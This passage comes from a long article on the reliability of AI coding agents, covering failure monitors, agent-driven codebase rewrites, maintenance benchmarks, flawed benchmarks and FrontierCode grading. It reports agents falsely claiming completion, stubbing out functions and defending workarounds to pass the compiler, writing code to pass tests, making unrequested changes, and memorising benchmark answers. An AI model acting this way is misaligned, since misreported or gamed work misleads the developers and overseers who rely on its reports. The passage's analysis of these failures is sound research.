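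*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that current agents often leave work unfinished and report it misleadingly. It suggests that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task without reliably checking that they did. On easy tasks, agents appear to finish by actually finishing, but harder or more tedious tasks take more effort to complete and no more effort to claim as complete. If this is right, better models will fabricate less on today's tasks but may still fabricate on tasks at the edge of their abilities.

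In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine of the agents' reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion was false. A team can therefore usually believe an agent that says it is stuck, but should run the code before accepting that the work is done.

### Why a live monitor missed most failures

If failing runs go wrong early and continue for a long time, stopping them soon after they go wrong would save a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues tested whether another model could recognise such runs as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which ended in failure, cut off at various points. The model had to decide whether each run was already past recovery, without knowing how it ended.

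The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but even its better version found only 28.8% of the runs that were already lost. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery. This is partly because a monitor often had only one step to act after the decisive error. Failures are also hard to detect because a run based on a false assumption can look sensible. In the website example, the agent was competently writing pages in what appeared to be the right place.

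The monitor found 18.2% of lost runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. Detection improved most where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%, because the monitor can't detect an omission without the requirements to check against. Detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32%. Detection of problems in the environment, which tend to produce error messages, rose only from 38% to 42%. False alarms in the early steps of successful runs stayed at 2–3%, so the monitor wasn't simply predicting failure whenever a task looked difficult.

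Newer judges also often fail to locate mistakes after a run has ended. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on failed coding and terminal runs. The best model picked the same first mistake as the human annotators in fewer than a third of those runs. The annotators found no single turning point in about 43% of failures.

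### Do newer models fail in the same way?

A more direct test of where a run went wrong is to restart the agent from each point and see how often it still succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model from 2026 that solved 68% of its runs on 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They define the value of a run after t steps as

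V(t) = P(success | the first t steps, with the remaining step budget)

At the start, V equals the agent's usual pass rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. The researchers estimated the values in between by rebuilding the exact state of the files after a given step and letting the agent continue from there many times. The decisive step is the one with the largest fall in V. In a task from the plotting library matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations that started just before step 6. At step 6 it ran a search that led it towards the wrong part of the code, and all 32 continuations from after that step failed.

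Across 47 failed runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, close to the ratio of the Terminal-Bench medians (step 7 of 27, or 26%). In 35 of the runs it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading files. The chance of success became negligible a median of six steps after the decisive one. The timing was almost the same for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. This is good evidence that the decisive step tends to come early in newer models too, though the two models are from the same family and neither is close to the frontier.

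There is less support for the idea that a single error decides a run. In 30 of the 47 runs, no one step accounted for even half of the drop in the agent's chance of success, which declined gradually. Model judges and a human annotator were also poor at identifying the cause. The chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the mistakes the judges picked, or at 5 of the 10 human choices that the researchers tested. The labels in the Terminal-Bench study may have similar errors, so its median of step 7 is more trustworthy than its choice of step in any particular run.

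In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same office-type tasks, such as updating calendars and spreadsheets. Lee found no significant difference in how closely the runs followed the usual set of tools until three-quarters of the way through, which is evidence against early errors. But this measure records only which tools an agent used, so it can't distinguish an agent that opens the right file and misunderstands it from one that understands it. Most of the decisive steps in Shen and colleagues' runs were inconspicuous in this way.

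### Whether early detection raises success

Restarting a failing run can help if the harness does it at the right time. Shen and colleagues considered restarting whenever a fresh attempt, using only the remaining steps, was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that this would raise the pass rate on the tasks they studied from 44% to 57%. When they restarted 30 failed runs at these points, the new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Restarting at a step chosen by a model judge lowered success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

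These gains are not yet achievable in practice. Measuring one run's values took 331 continuations on average, far more computation than attempting the task again. The calculation also assumes that the harness never restarts a run that would have succeeded, and it covers only the 14% of tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A 13-point gain on those tasks would raise the overall pass rate by about 2 points.

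A useful monitor would have to detect the same loss of value from the run's record alone. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several predictors that need little compute on 147,002 runs by open models. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the predictors picked the successful one about 50% of the time after 20,000 tokens, no better than chance. By then, 88% of the runs in the largest collection had executed a test. Many published monitors appear more accurate because their evaluations mix easy and hard tasks. Across tasks, ranking runs only by how often agents solve each task placed successes above failures 97% of the time, but this ranking can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this problem in runtime predictors across several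 benchmarks.

In 216 of the 224 settings that Srinivasan and colleagues simulated, letting a run continue gave a higher success rate at lower cost than restarting it from scratch. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, for example, Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent solved 28.7% of tasks when left alone and 20.7% when the harness restarted the less promising half of its runs. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the repository and leaves less of the budget for the next attempt. The study didn't test large models as monitors, so better detection of unpromising runs may be possible.

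Restarting an agent's run helps more when the new attempt keeps the earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop runs by Qwen3.6-27B that seemed likely to fail. Restarting from scratch barely changed the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, which went from 66.6% to 66.8%. Keeping the repository edits from the stopped run raised it to 71.8%.

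Another option is to correct the agent without stopping it. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a second model to inspect the run at intervals. If the agent is doing reasonably well, this monitor adds advice and waits longer before inspecting again. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed action before it runs, asks for another and resumes frequent inspections. Adding the monitor to mini-SWE-agent raised the number of bug-fixing tasks solved by 76 out of 300, or 25 percentage points. A rival monitor based on fixed rules had 152 failed runs. In 35 of them it never intervened, because the agents misdiagnosed the bug or repaired it incompletely without the repetitive actions that the rules looked for.

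It is hard to tell how much of the 25-point gain comes from detecting failures. In the team's preliminary experiments, the agent used GPT-5-mini and the monitor used GPT-5.2, a stronger model whose suggestions could have helped apart from any failure detection. A fairer test would compare the monitor with the same amount of GPT-5.2 help given at random moments, or with GPT-5.2 doing the whole task.

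A harness can also avoid prediction by letting several runs finish and choosing among them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* introduces Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters trained to judge each step of a run. When Scout chose among five finished runs per task, it reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. The runs Scout chose among came from much newer models than the runs in its training data, so its judgement carried over to some extent. But every task requires several complete runs, so selection is most attractive where avoiding mistakes matters more than saving computation.

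## Writing and maintaining large programs: Bun, GitHub and OpenAI

Most of the runs discussed so far last a few dozen steps and end in a small change. Since mid-2025, engineers have also used coding agents to produce programs of 100,000 to a million lines, far more than one run can write. They divide the work among many runs and use executable checks (tests, compilers or reference programs) to find out automatically whether it is right. The best-documented projects are rewrites, in which agents translate a working program into another programming language.

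### Bun: everything at once

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release memory too early, the program can crash. Bun had a long list of such bugs. The Rust language releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that moving Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

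In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes the model, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

Sumner chose a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the old code. After about three hours of discussion, Claude wrote a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to a library, but Rust released it before the library could use it. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer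 caught the mistake.

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a repository ran Git commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and spread 64 agents over four copies of the repository. The agents then wrote up to about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet.

The first executable check was the Rust compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors. The harness grouped them by component and divided them among the agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and they defended other workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped using such workarounds.

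The second check was Bun's own test suite, which on Linux contains about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions. Bun's developers had written these tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the tests ran unchanged on the Rust version. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The agents' work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

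Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed the instructions that had led to it and let the agents redo the work. Sumner also read much of the new code next to the old, but nobody can read a million lines carefully in that time.

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, but the agent had translated this one into a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler removes from the version users get. Without the file on the list, live updating broke for some web projects,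 though it still worked in the developers' own builds. Elsewhere an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

All these mistakes got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. The true number is probably higher than 19, because in July the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside a few products, including Claude Code. But the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used to take 6,745 megabytes of memory and now takes 609. Some of these improvements come from work after the merge, but users appear to be better off overall.

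*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) raises a different objection, noting that the port contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections in which the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. Sumner replies that these blocks make up about 4% of the code and that 78% of them are one line long, usually a call into a library written in C or C++. Four percent is a modest share for a program that depends on such libraries. But memory safety was the reason for the rewrite, and an unsafe block can contain a memory error that no test triggers.

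### GitHub: one component at a time

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the harness behind the company's coding agent. The original was written in TypeScript and needed a separate program, Node.js, to run it. GitHub wanted a version that other software could include directly, so Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led a rewrite in Rust that took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite would not have been affordable before agents. By his own accounting, reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the models cost about $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of his time, whereas it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

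Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect old and new parts. GitHub chose to write that code, using an interface between the two languages so that finished Rust components could run alongside the remaining TypeScript. Its agents ported one component per pull request. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team combined automated tests with human review and needed 128 pull requests. It also shipped 135 releases during the port, nearly two per working day. Because a faulty component reaches users as part of a limited change, developers can trace and undo it more easily than a mistake in Bun's port, which arrived with a million other new lines.

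The human review can't have been very close, since the average pull request added more than 6,000 lines of Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all of the new code. Jovanović also points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, although GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents".

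### A C compiler from an empty repository

Both rewrites began with a working program, but in an experiment at Anthropic, agents wrote one from scratch, with an existing program to compare their work with. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in two weeks. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed about 99% of a demanding set of tests from GCC, the most widely used free C compiler.

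Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. With small test programs, each agent could work on a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it is a single huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel didn't work, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had compiled. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

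Some users couldn't compile even the one-line "hello world" program in the project's instructions, because the compiler didn't find the standard files it needed on their machines. The compiler also relied on GCC for part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Some critics objected to the description "from scratch" because Claude had learned from existing compilers in training. Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM compiler project, judged the result a competent textbook design but thought parts of it were written to pass the tests rather than to work in general. Carlini largely agreed about the limits and reported that, towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

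| Project | Size | Time | Model cost | Main executable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 780,000 lines | 11 days | $165,000 | Bun's existing tests |
| GitHub's runtime | over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Automated tests |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | $20,000 | GCC and its tests |

The models cost 15 to 21 cents a line in all three projects. These figures leave out people's time and, more importantly, the years others had already spent writing the tests.

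### Why rewriting is easier than designing

Many decisions about what a new program should do can't be checked by a test. Engineer's Codex gives examples such as how an interface should feel and whether a function needs to exist. In a rewrite, the right behaviour is whatever the old program does, so an agent that is unsure can read the old code, or give both programs the same input and compare the results. Such comparisons also provide an almost unlimited supply of tests.

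An existing program also makes it easier to divide the work. Each Zig file in Bun had exactly one Rust counterpart, so dozens of agents could translate files at the same time without agreeing on a design. Later, the compiler errors and failing tests provided lists of small, separate jobs. The designer of a new program must first decide how to divide it into parts, and a bad decision affects everyone's work.

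All of this depends on how well the tests cover what the old program does. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss a system's hidden behaviour, and Bun's 19 regressions fit that description. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises Microsoft's aim of rewriting a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, ideally at a million lines per engineer per month, and calls it "dangerously naive" to think that a few engineers could modernise several million lines of code within months. Sumner has since matched Microsoft's ideal rate on one codebase, so the objection is too strong as a general rule. But Sumner knew Bun better than anyone and had a million assertions to check the result. Many old systems in banks and government have few tests, and the people who wrote them have retired. Someone would have to establish what such a system does before an agent could safely replace it.

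With good enough tests, it may not matter much that nobody reads all the code. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a chip company whose engineers didn't review code by default, because they trusted their tests to find the mistakes. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But its testers had spent their careers on testing, and according to the post, software companies rarely have people with comparable skills.

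### Changing the same program a hundred times

A rewrite is finished when the new program matches the old one, but maintenance continues as long as users ask for changes, and each change can break an earlier one. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many changes agents can make before they break an earlier one.

The agent first writes a small server program that stores and returns records, such as users and orders, over the web. It then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes, such as adding a field, renaming a type of record or calculating a new statistic. A program that uses no language model generates tests for every request. The tests check the whole server through its web interface, and the project ends at the first request the agent can't complete correctly. The agent never sees the tests, but its instructions contain everything it needs to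 pass them. In the longest projects, the server grows to about 6,000 lines.

The researchers ran seven open models in six harnesses on 20 such projects. When a single failure ended the project, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, lasted longest, averaging 6.2 turns in Mini-SWE-agent, counting the initial version as a turn. Four of the seven models averaged less than 1.5 turns in every harness. A typical mistake was to accept an empty value in a field that the instructions say can't be empty. The instructions stay in the agent's working folder throughout, but the researchers suspect that agents give them less attention as the conversation grows. Some agents also made changes that nobody had requested. One was told to add a text field for a type of activity but created a fixed list of permitted activities instead.

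Agents lasted much longer when they could see the test results and try again. The table shows the averages for GLM-5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

| What happened after a failed test | Average turns passed |
|---|---|
| The project ended | 4.5 |
| Two retries, knowing only that some test had failed | 10.7 |
| Two retries with detailed error messages | 57.0 |

Most of the gain came from the error messages, not the extra attempts. Another model, Qwen3.5, averaged 2.8 turns when the feedback showed only that a test had failed and 39.4 when it included the details. The stronger models' results improved with retries up to about five attempts, then levelled off.

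The harness also affected results. With the same detailed feedback, GLM-5 averaged only 15.1 turns in Mini-SWE-agent, although it had done slightly better there without feedback. When agents had up to ten retries, many projects ended for reasons unrelated to the code. OpenHands, for example, raised an error if an agent sent the same message four times in a row. The error stayed in the session and blocked every later request, which ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 projects. Some agents tried to stop their server with a command so broad that it also shut down the harness they were running in.

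The study includes no closed models, because testing GPT-5.5 in a single harness would have cost about $22,700. The best models of late 2026 would probably last longer than 6 turns without feedback. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more likely to hold, but it shows the value of feedback from nearly perfect tests. Sobal and colleagues could test every requirement automatically because a program had generated the requirements. A team adding a feature to a real product usually has to write the new tests itself or let the agent write them.

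### A codebase written entirely by agents

OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how a team handled this problem on a new product. In August 2025 three engineers started with an empty repository and decided to write no code by hand. Codex wrote the application, its tests and its documentation. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, the team had grown to seven, and hundreds of people at OpenAI were using the product. OpenAI estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

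The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The codebase averages almost 700 lines per pull request, so reading all of it would have meant more than 2,300 lines a day for each engineer. The team instead spent its time on the agents' working environment, and three of its practices address problems that any long-lived codebase has.

The first problem was how to give the agents instructions. The team began with one long AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many coding agents load at the start of a run. The file left less room for the task, soon went out of date, and contained so many rules that the agents couldn't pick out the important ones. The engineers cut it to about 100 lines that serve as a table of contents for fuller documents on the product's design, current plans and known weaknesses. An agent now opens only the documents its task requires.

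Instructions alone were not enough to keep the code's structure intact. The engineers divided each area of the product into fixed layers, from data definitions at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and allowed code to depend only on the layers beneath it. Linters, programs that check code against rules without running it, enforce this. If an agent connects the data layer directly to a screen, for example, the linter rejects the code with an error message that explains what to do instead. This puts the advice in the agent's prompt when the agent needs it. In StaminaBench, agents often forgot written instructions but made good use of specific error messages, which suggests why this works better than a rule in a document.

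The last problem was that the code gradually got worse, because agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, including the bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, removing the results, and still couldn't keep up. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Codex now scans the code regularly for violations and opens small pull requests to correct them. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

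OpenAI sells Codex, and the counts of lines and pull requests measure output and don't show how often the product failed. The company acknowledges that it doesn't know how the structure of such a codebase will hold up over several years. In an online discussion of *Harness engineering*, one reader compared the method to a compiler that produces a slightly different program on every build and then tries to patch the differences. The comparison is fair for anything that no test or linter covers, but differences between runs matter less for the properties that are covered.

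Microsoft's .NET team has been more cautious with agents. Its dotnet/runtime repository contains the core of a programming platform that much other software depends on, and the team remains responsible for everything it releases. In ten months, agents opened 878 pull requests there, and the team merged 535 (61%). At OpenAI's rate, three engineers would merge that many in about ten weeks.

### Does each step towards full reliability cost as much as the last?

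Projects like these lead some people to expect that agents will soon work without supervision. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that they expect this because they misread percentages. Going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, a tenfold improvement, although it sounds like an improvement of only 9%. Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks this step is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. A web browser that roughly works, like the one agents built in an experiment by the company Cursor, may therefore be very far from one that people could rely on.

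Gorman also has a formula for the reliability of a single step. In *Agentic Horizons*, on Codemanship's Blog, it appears as

R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

where C is the chance that the model gets the step right and P is the chance that a check catches the error if it doesn't. With C and P both at 90%, R is 99%. Like the earlier calculation of how checks reduce errors, the formula assumes that the agent repairs every error a check finds.

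StaminaBench provides rough numbers for the formula. If an agent passes each turn with the same probability p, the average number of turns it passes before failing is p/(1 − p). GLM-5 averaged 4.5 turns in OpenCode without feedback, which corresponds to a p of about 82%. With detailed feedback it averaged 57 turns, which corresponds to about 98.8%, allowing for the 101-turn limit on each project. Test results and two retries cut the failure rate from about 18% to 1.2%, a fifteenfold improvement with the same model. In Gorman's terms, the checks led to a successful repair in about 93% of the turns that would otherwise have failed. The estimate is crude because later turns are harder than early ones and some projects are harder than others, but the improvement is clearly larger than the tenfold step Gorman describes.

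The step was easy for the agent because someone else had supplied the tests. Gorman says that checks this good take a lot of work to build, and Bun's developers had indeed been building up their test suite for years before the port. But once a suite exists, agents can reuse it with little extra work. Gorman's wall is therefore lowest for rewrites and other work that has thorough checks, and highest for new products whose requirements nobody has yet turned into tests.

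The results also support Gorman's view that the remaining errors become harder to remove. StaminaBench's agents gained little after about five attempts. After Bun's port had passed every test, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began continuously feeding random input to its parsers (the parts that read code and data files). The parsers have since run 100 billion times, leading to around 15 fixes.

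Gorman is less convincing on the models themselves. *Agentic Horizons* argues that, because of physics, language models are very unlikely to become much more reliable. Yet the growth of METR's time horizons suggests that error rates are still falling, although it can't show whether this holds at the 99% reliability that Gorman cares about. *It's time to be right* (2026) hypothesizes that defects will limit the use of AI agents more than lack of capability will.

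The post distinguishes how frequent defects are from how serious they are, which a single reliability figure can't do. One of Bun's 19 regressions printed a stray letter "r" after package names, while another crashed the program when it read certain text files. A team can accept many errors like the first but very few like the second, so how much checking is worth doing depends on the product and on what its users would lose from an error.

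Gorman expects the most economical arrangement to keep a person closely involved. In all of these projects, people wrote little or none of the code, but they chose the checks, changed the agents' instructions when the same mistake kept appearing, and decided how far to trust a good result. After Bun's port passed all its tests, Sumner was confident enough to merge it but not yet to release it.

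## Whether the code would be merged: FrontierCode and cheating on tests

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Even if it is correct, the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may refuse it. Suppose a hotel billing program assumes that February always has 28 days. The hotel reports that a guest who stayed from 28 February to 1 March 2024 paid for one night instead of two, and the team adds a test that checks that this stay counts as two nights.

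An agent could fix the bug with the date library that the rest of the program already uses. It could instead add a line that returns 2 for exactly those two dates, but then the hotel would lose a night's income again in 2028. Or it could write its own 60-line calendar, which gets every date right but leaves the team with a second calendar to maintain. All three patches pass the test, but a sensible maintainer would merge only the one that uses the library.

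### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good code. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

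In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add a feature to the code checker pylint. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task description didn't mention that name, so a working solution that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

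OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks (59.4% of 138) make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had also memorized answers. The benchmark's bugs come from public projects, and developers train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the Django framework added such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of the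 original fixes or descriptions word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed". A difference of a few points between two companies' models means very little. Experiments that compare a model with itself, such as Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns, are less affected, because bad tests and remembered fixes affect every run alike.

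### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, and the fixes often span several files. By July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89.

To find the faults, they had strong agents, in four combinations of model and harness, attempt every task, and a language model examined each failure for signs that the task was faulty. One faulty task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample".

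Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flagged tasks. They could add a missing requirement to a task's instructions but could not change a test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the change was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. After the requirement to drop the ending was added to the Mac task's instructions, all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked solved the task, which none had solved before.

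When the tests were too weak, the engineers usually dropped the task. One such task was to add a cache, which keeps data at hand for reuse. A cache that never stored or found any data would have passed the tests.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, all but four. The weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2% overall but 52.9% of the 51 hardest tasks, compared with 98.0% for Opus 5. For two of the three open models that Dan and colleagues ran in several harnesses, the choice of harness hardly affected the score. Some of this success may come from memory, since the published fixes are older than the models. But many of the best agents' failures on the old version were evidently due to problems with its tasks.

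### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgement into a grade

Complete instructions make a benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work, because people who ask for a change rarely list everything they want. FrontierCode leaves more for the agent to infer. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, introduced the benchmark in June, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), from October, keeps most of that method and makes the tasks harder.

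More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects built FrontierCode's tasks from their own repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the agent also receives the project's general rules on testing and style. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories and includes security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1.

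For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some of them as blockers, faults that would stop the merge on their own. A solution's score is then

score = 0, if it fails any blocker
score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, otherwise

where xᵢ is 1 if the solution meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight the maintainer gave that criterion.

For the hotel bug, the maintainer's first blocker could be a hidden test of stays in other leap years, which the patch with two fixed dates would fail. Another blocker could require the agent to add its own test, which must fail when the grader runs it on the old code, because a test that passes before the fix can't be testing the fix. A size limit might exclude the 60-line calendar, and a language model could read the patch to see whether it uses the existing library. Clear variable names would add to the score without being a blocker.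 FrontierCode can also have a language model adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that solutions don't fail because of naming, as they did in the pylint task.

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed one real task of this kind. The maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will not. Other maintainers might have let this pass, so "mergeable" here means acceptable to one maintainer with high standards.

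Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

Each task author tested the grader by acting as a lazy programmer, trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader would reject it. Devin searched for further loopholes. The author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread out properly, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

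Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over older benchmarks, but they describe it in two different ways. In one place they say it means accepting fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro does, and in another they say it means making fewer grading errors of all kinds. They also made the comparison before SWE-Bench Pro was repaired.

During the audits for version 2.0, reviewers often found edge cases that the projects' own fixes did not handle. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the code that the project merged. Some of that merged code might therefore fail the benchmark, which would make FrontierCode stricter than the maintainers were.

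### What a score of 49.1% means

Cognition's launch results show how much the scores fell between versions.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

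In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 49.1% for the model, the best in its comparison. The score is the share of solutions that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those solutions, so it isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. The pass rate can't be below 49.1% and is probably well above it. If passing solutions average 80%, for example, about 61% of all solutions pass.

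The score also depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes, so it is not an error rate for everyday work. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the first version, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors. A maintainer who dislikes part of a patch normally asks for changes, but FrontierCode grades a single submission, and many people's first submissions would probably fail too.

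Judging by the score, the strongest agents almost always succeed when the instructions are complete, but fail far more often when they have to work out what a maintainer would want.

The little evidence available from maintainers' own decisions fits this. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. Microsoft's .NET team merged 61% of its agents' pull requests. That happens to match the pass rate calculated above, but the team chose which jobs to give the agents and could ask for corrections before merging.

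Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. In September its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's new model with a FrontierCode 1.1 score within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at 64% lower cost. FrontierCode 2.0 then put SWE-2 behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, both of which it had beaten before. Cognition is unlikely to have published that result if it was rigging the benchmark. The drop in SWE-2's score doesn't show that Cognition had trained it to suit the old version, because Kimi K3, the open model from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost just as many points.

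Cognition could also be biased in a subtler way, because it sells help with software engineering and benefits if people see the subject as difficult and Cognition as the judge of it. Outsiders can't easily check for this because the tasks are private, to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### Cheating as a reliability problem

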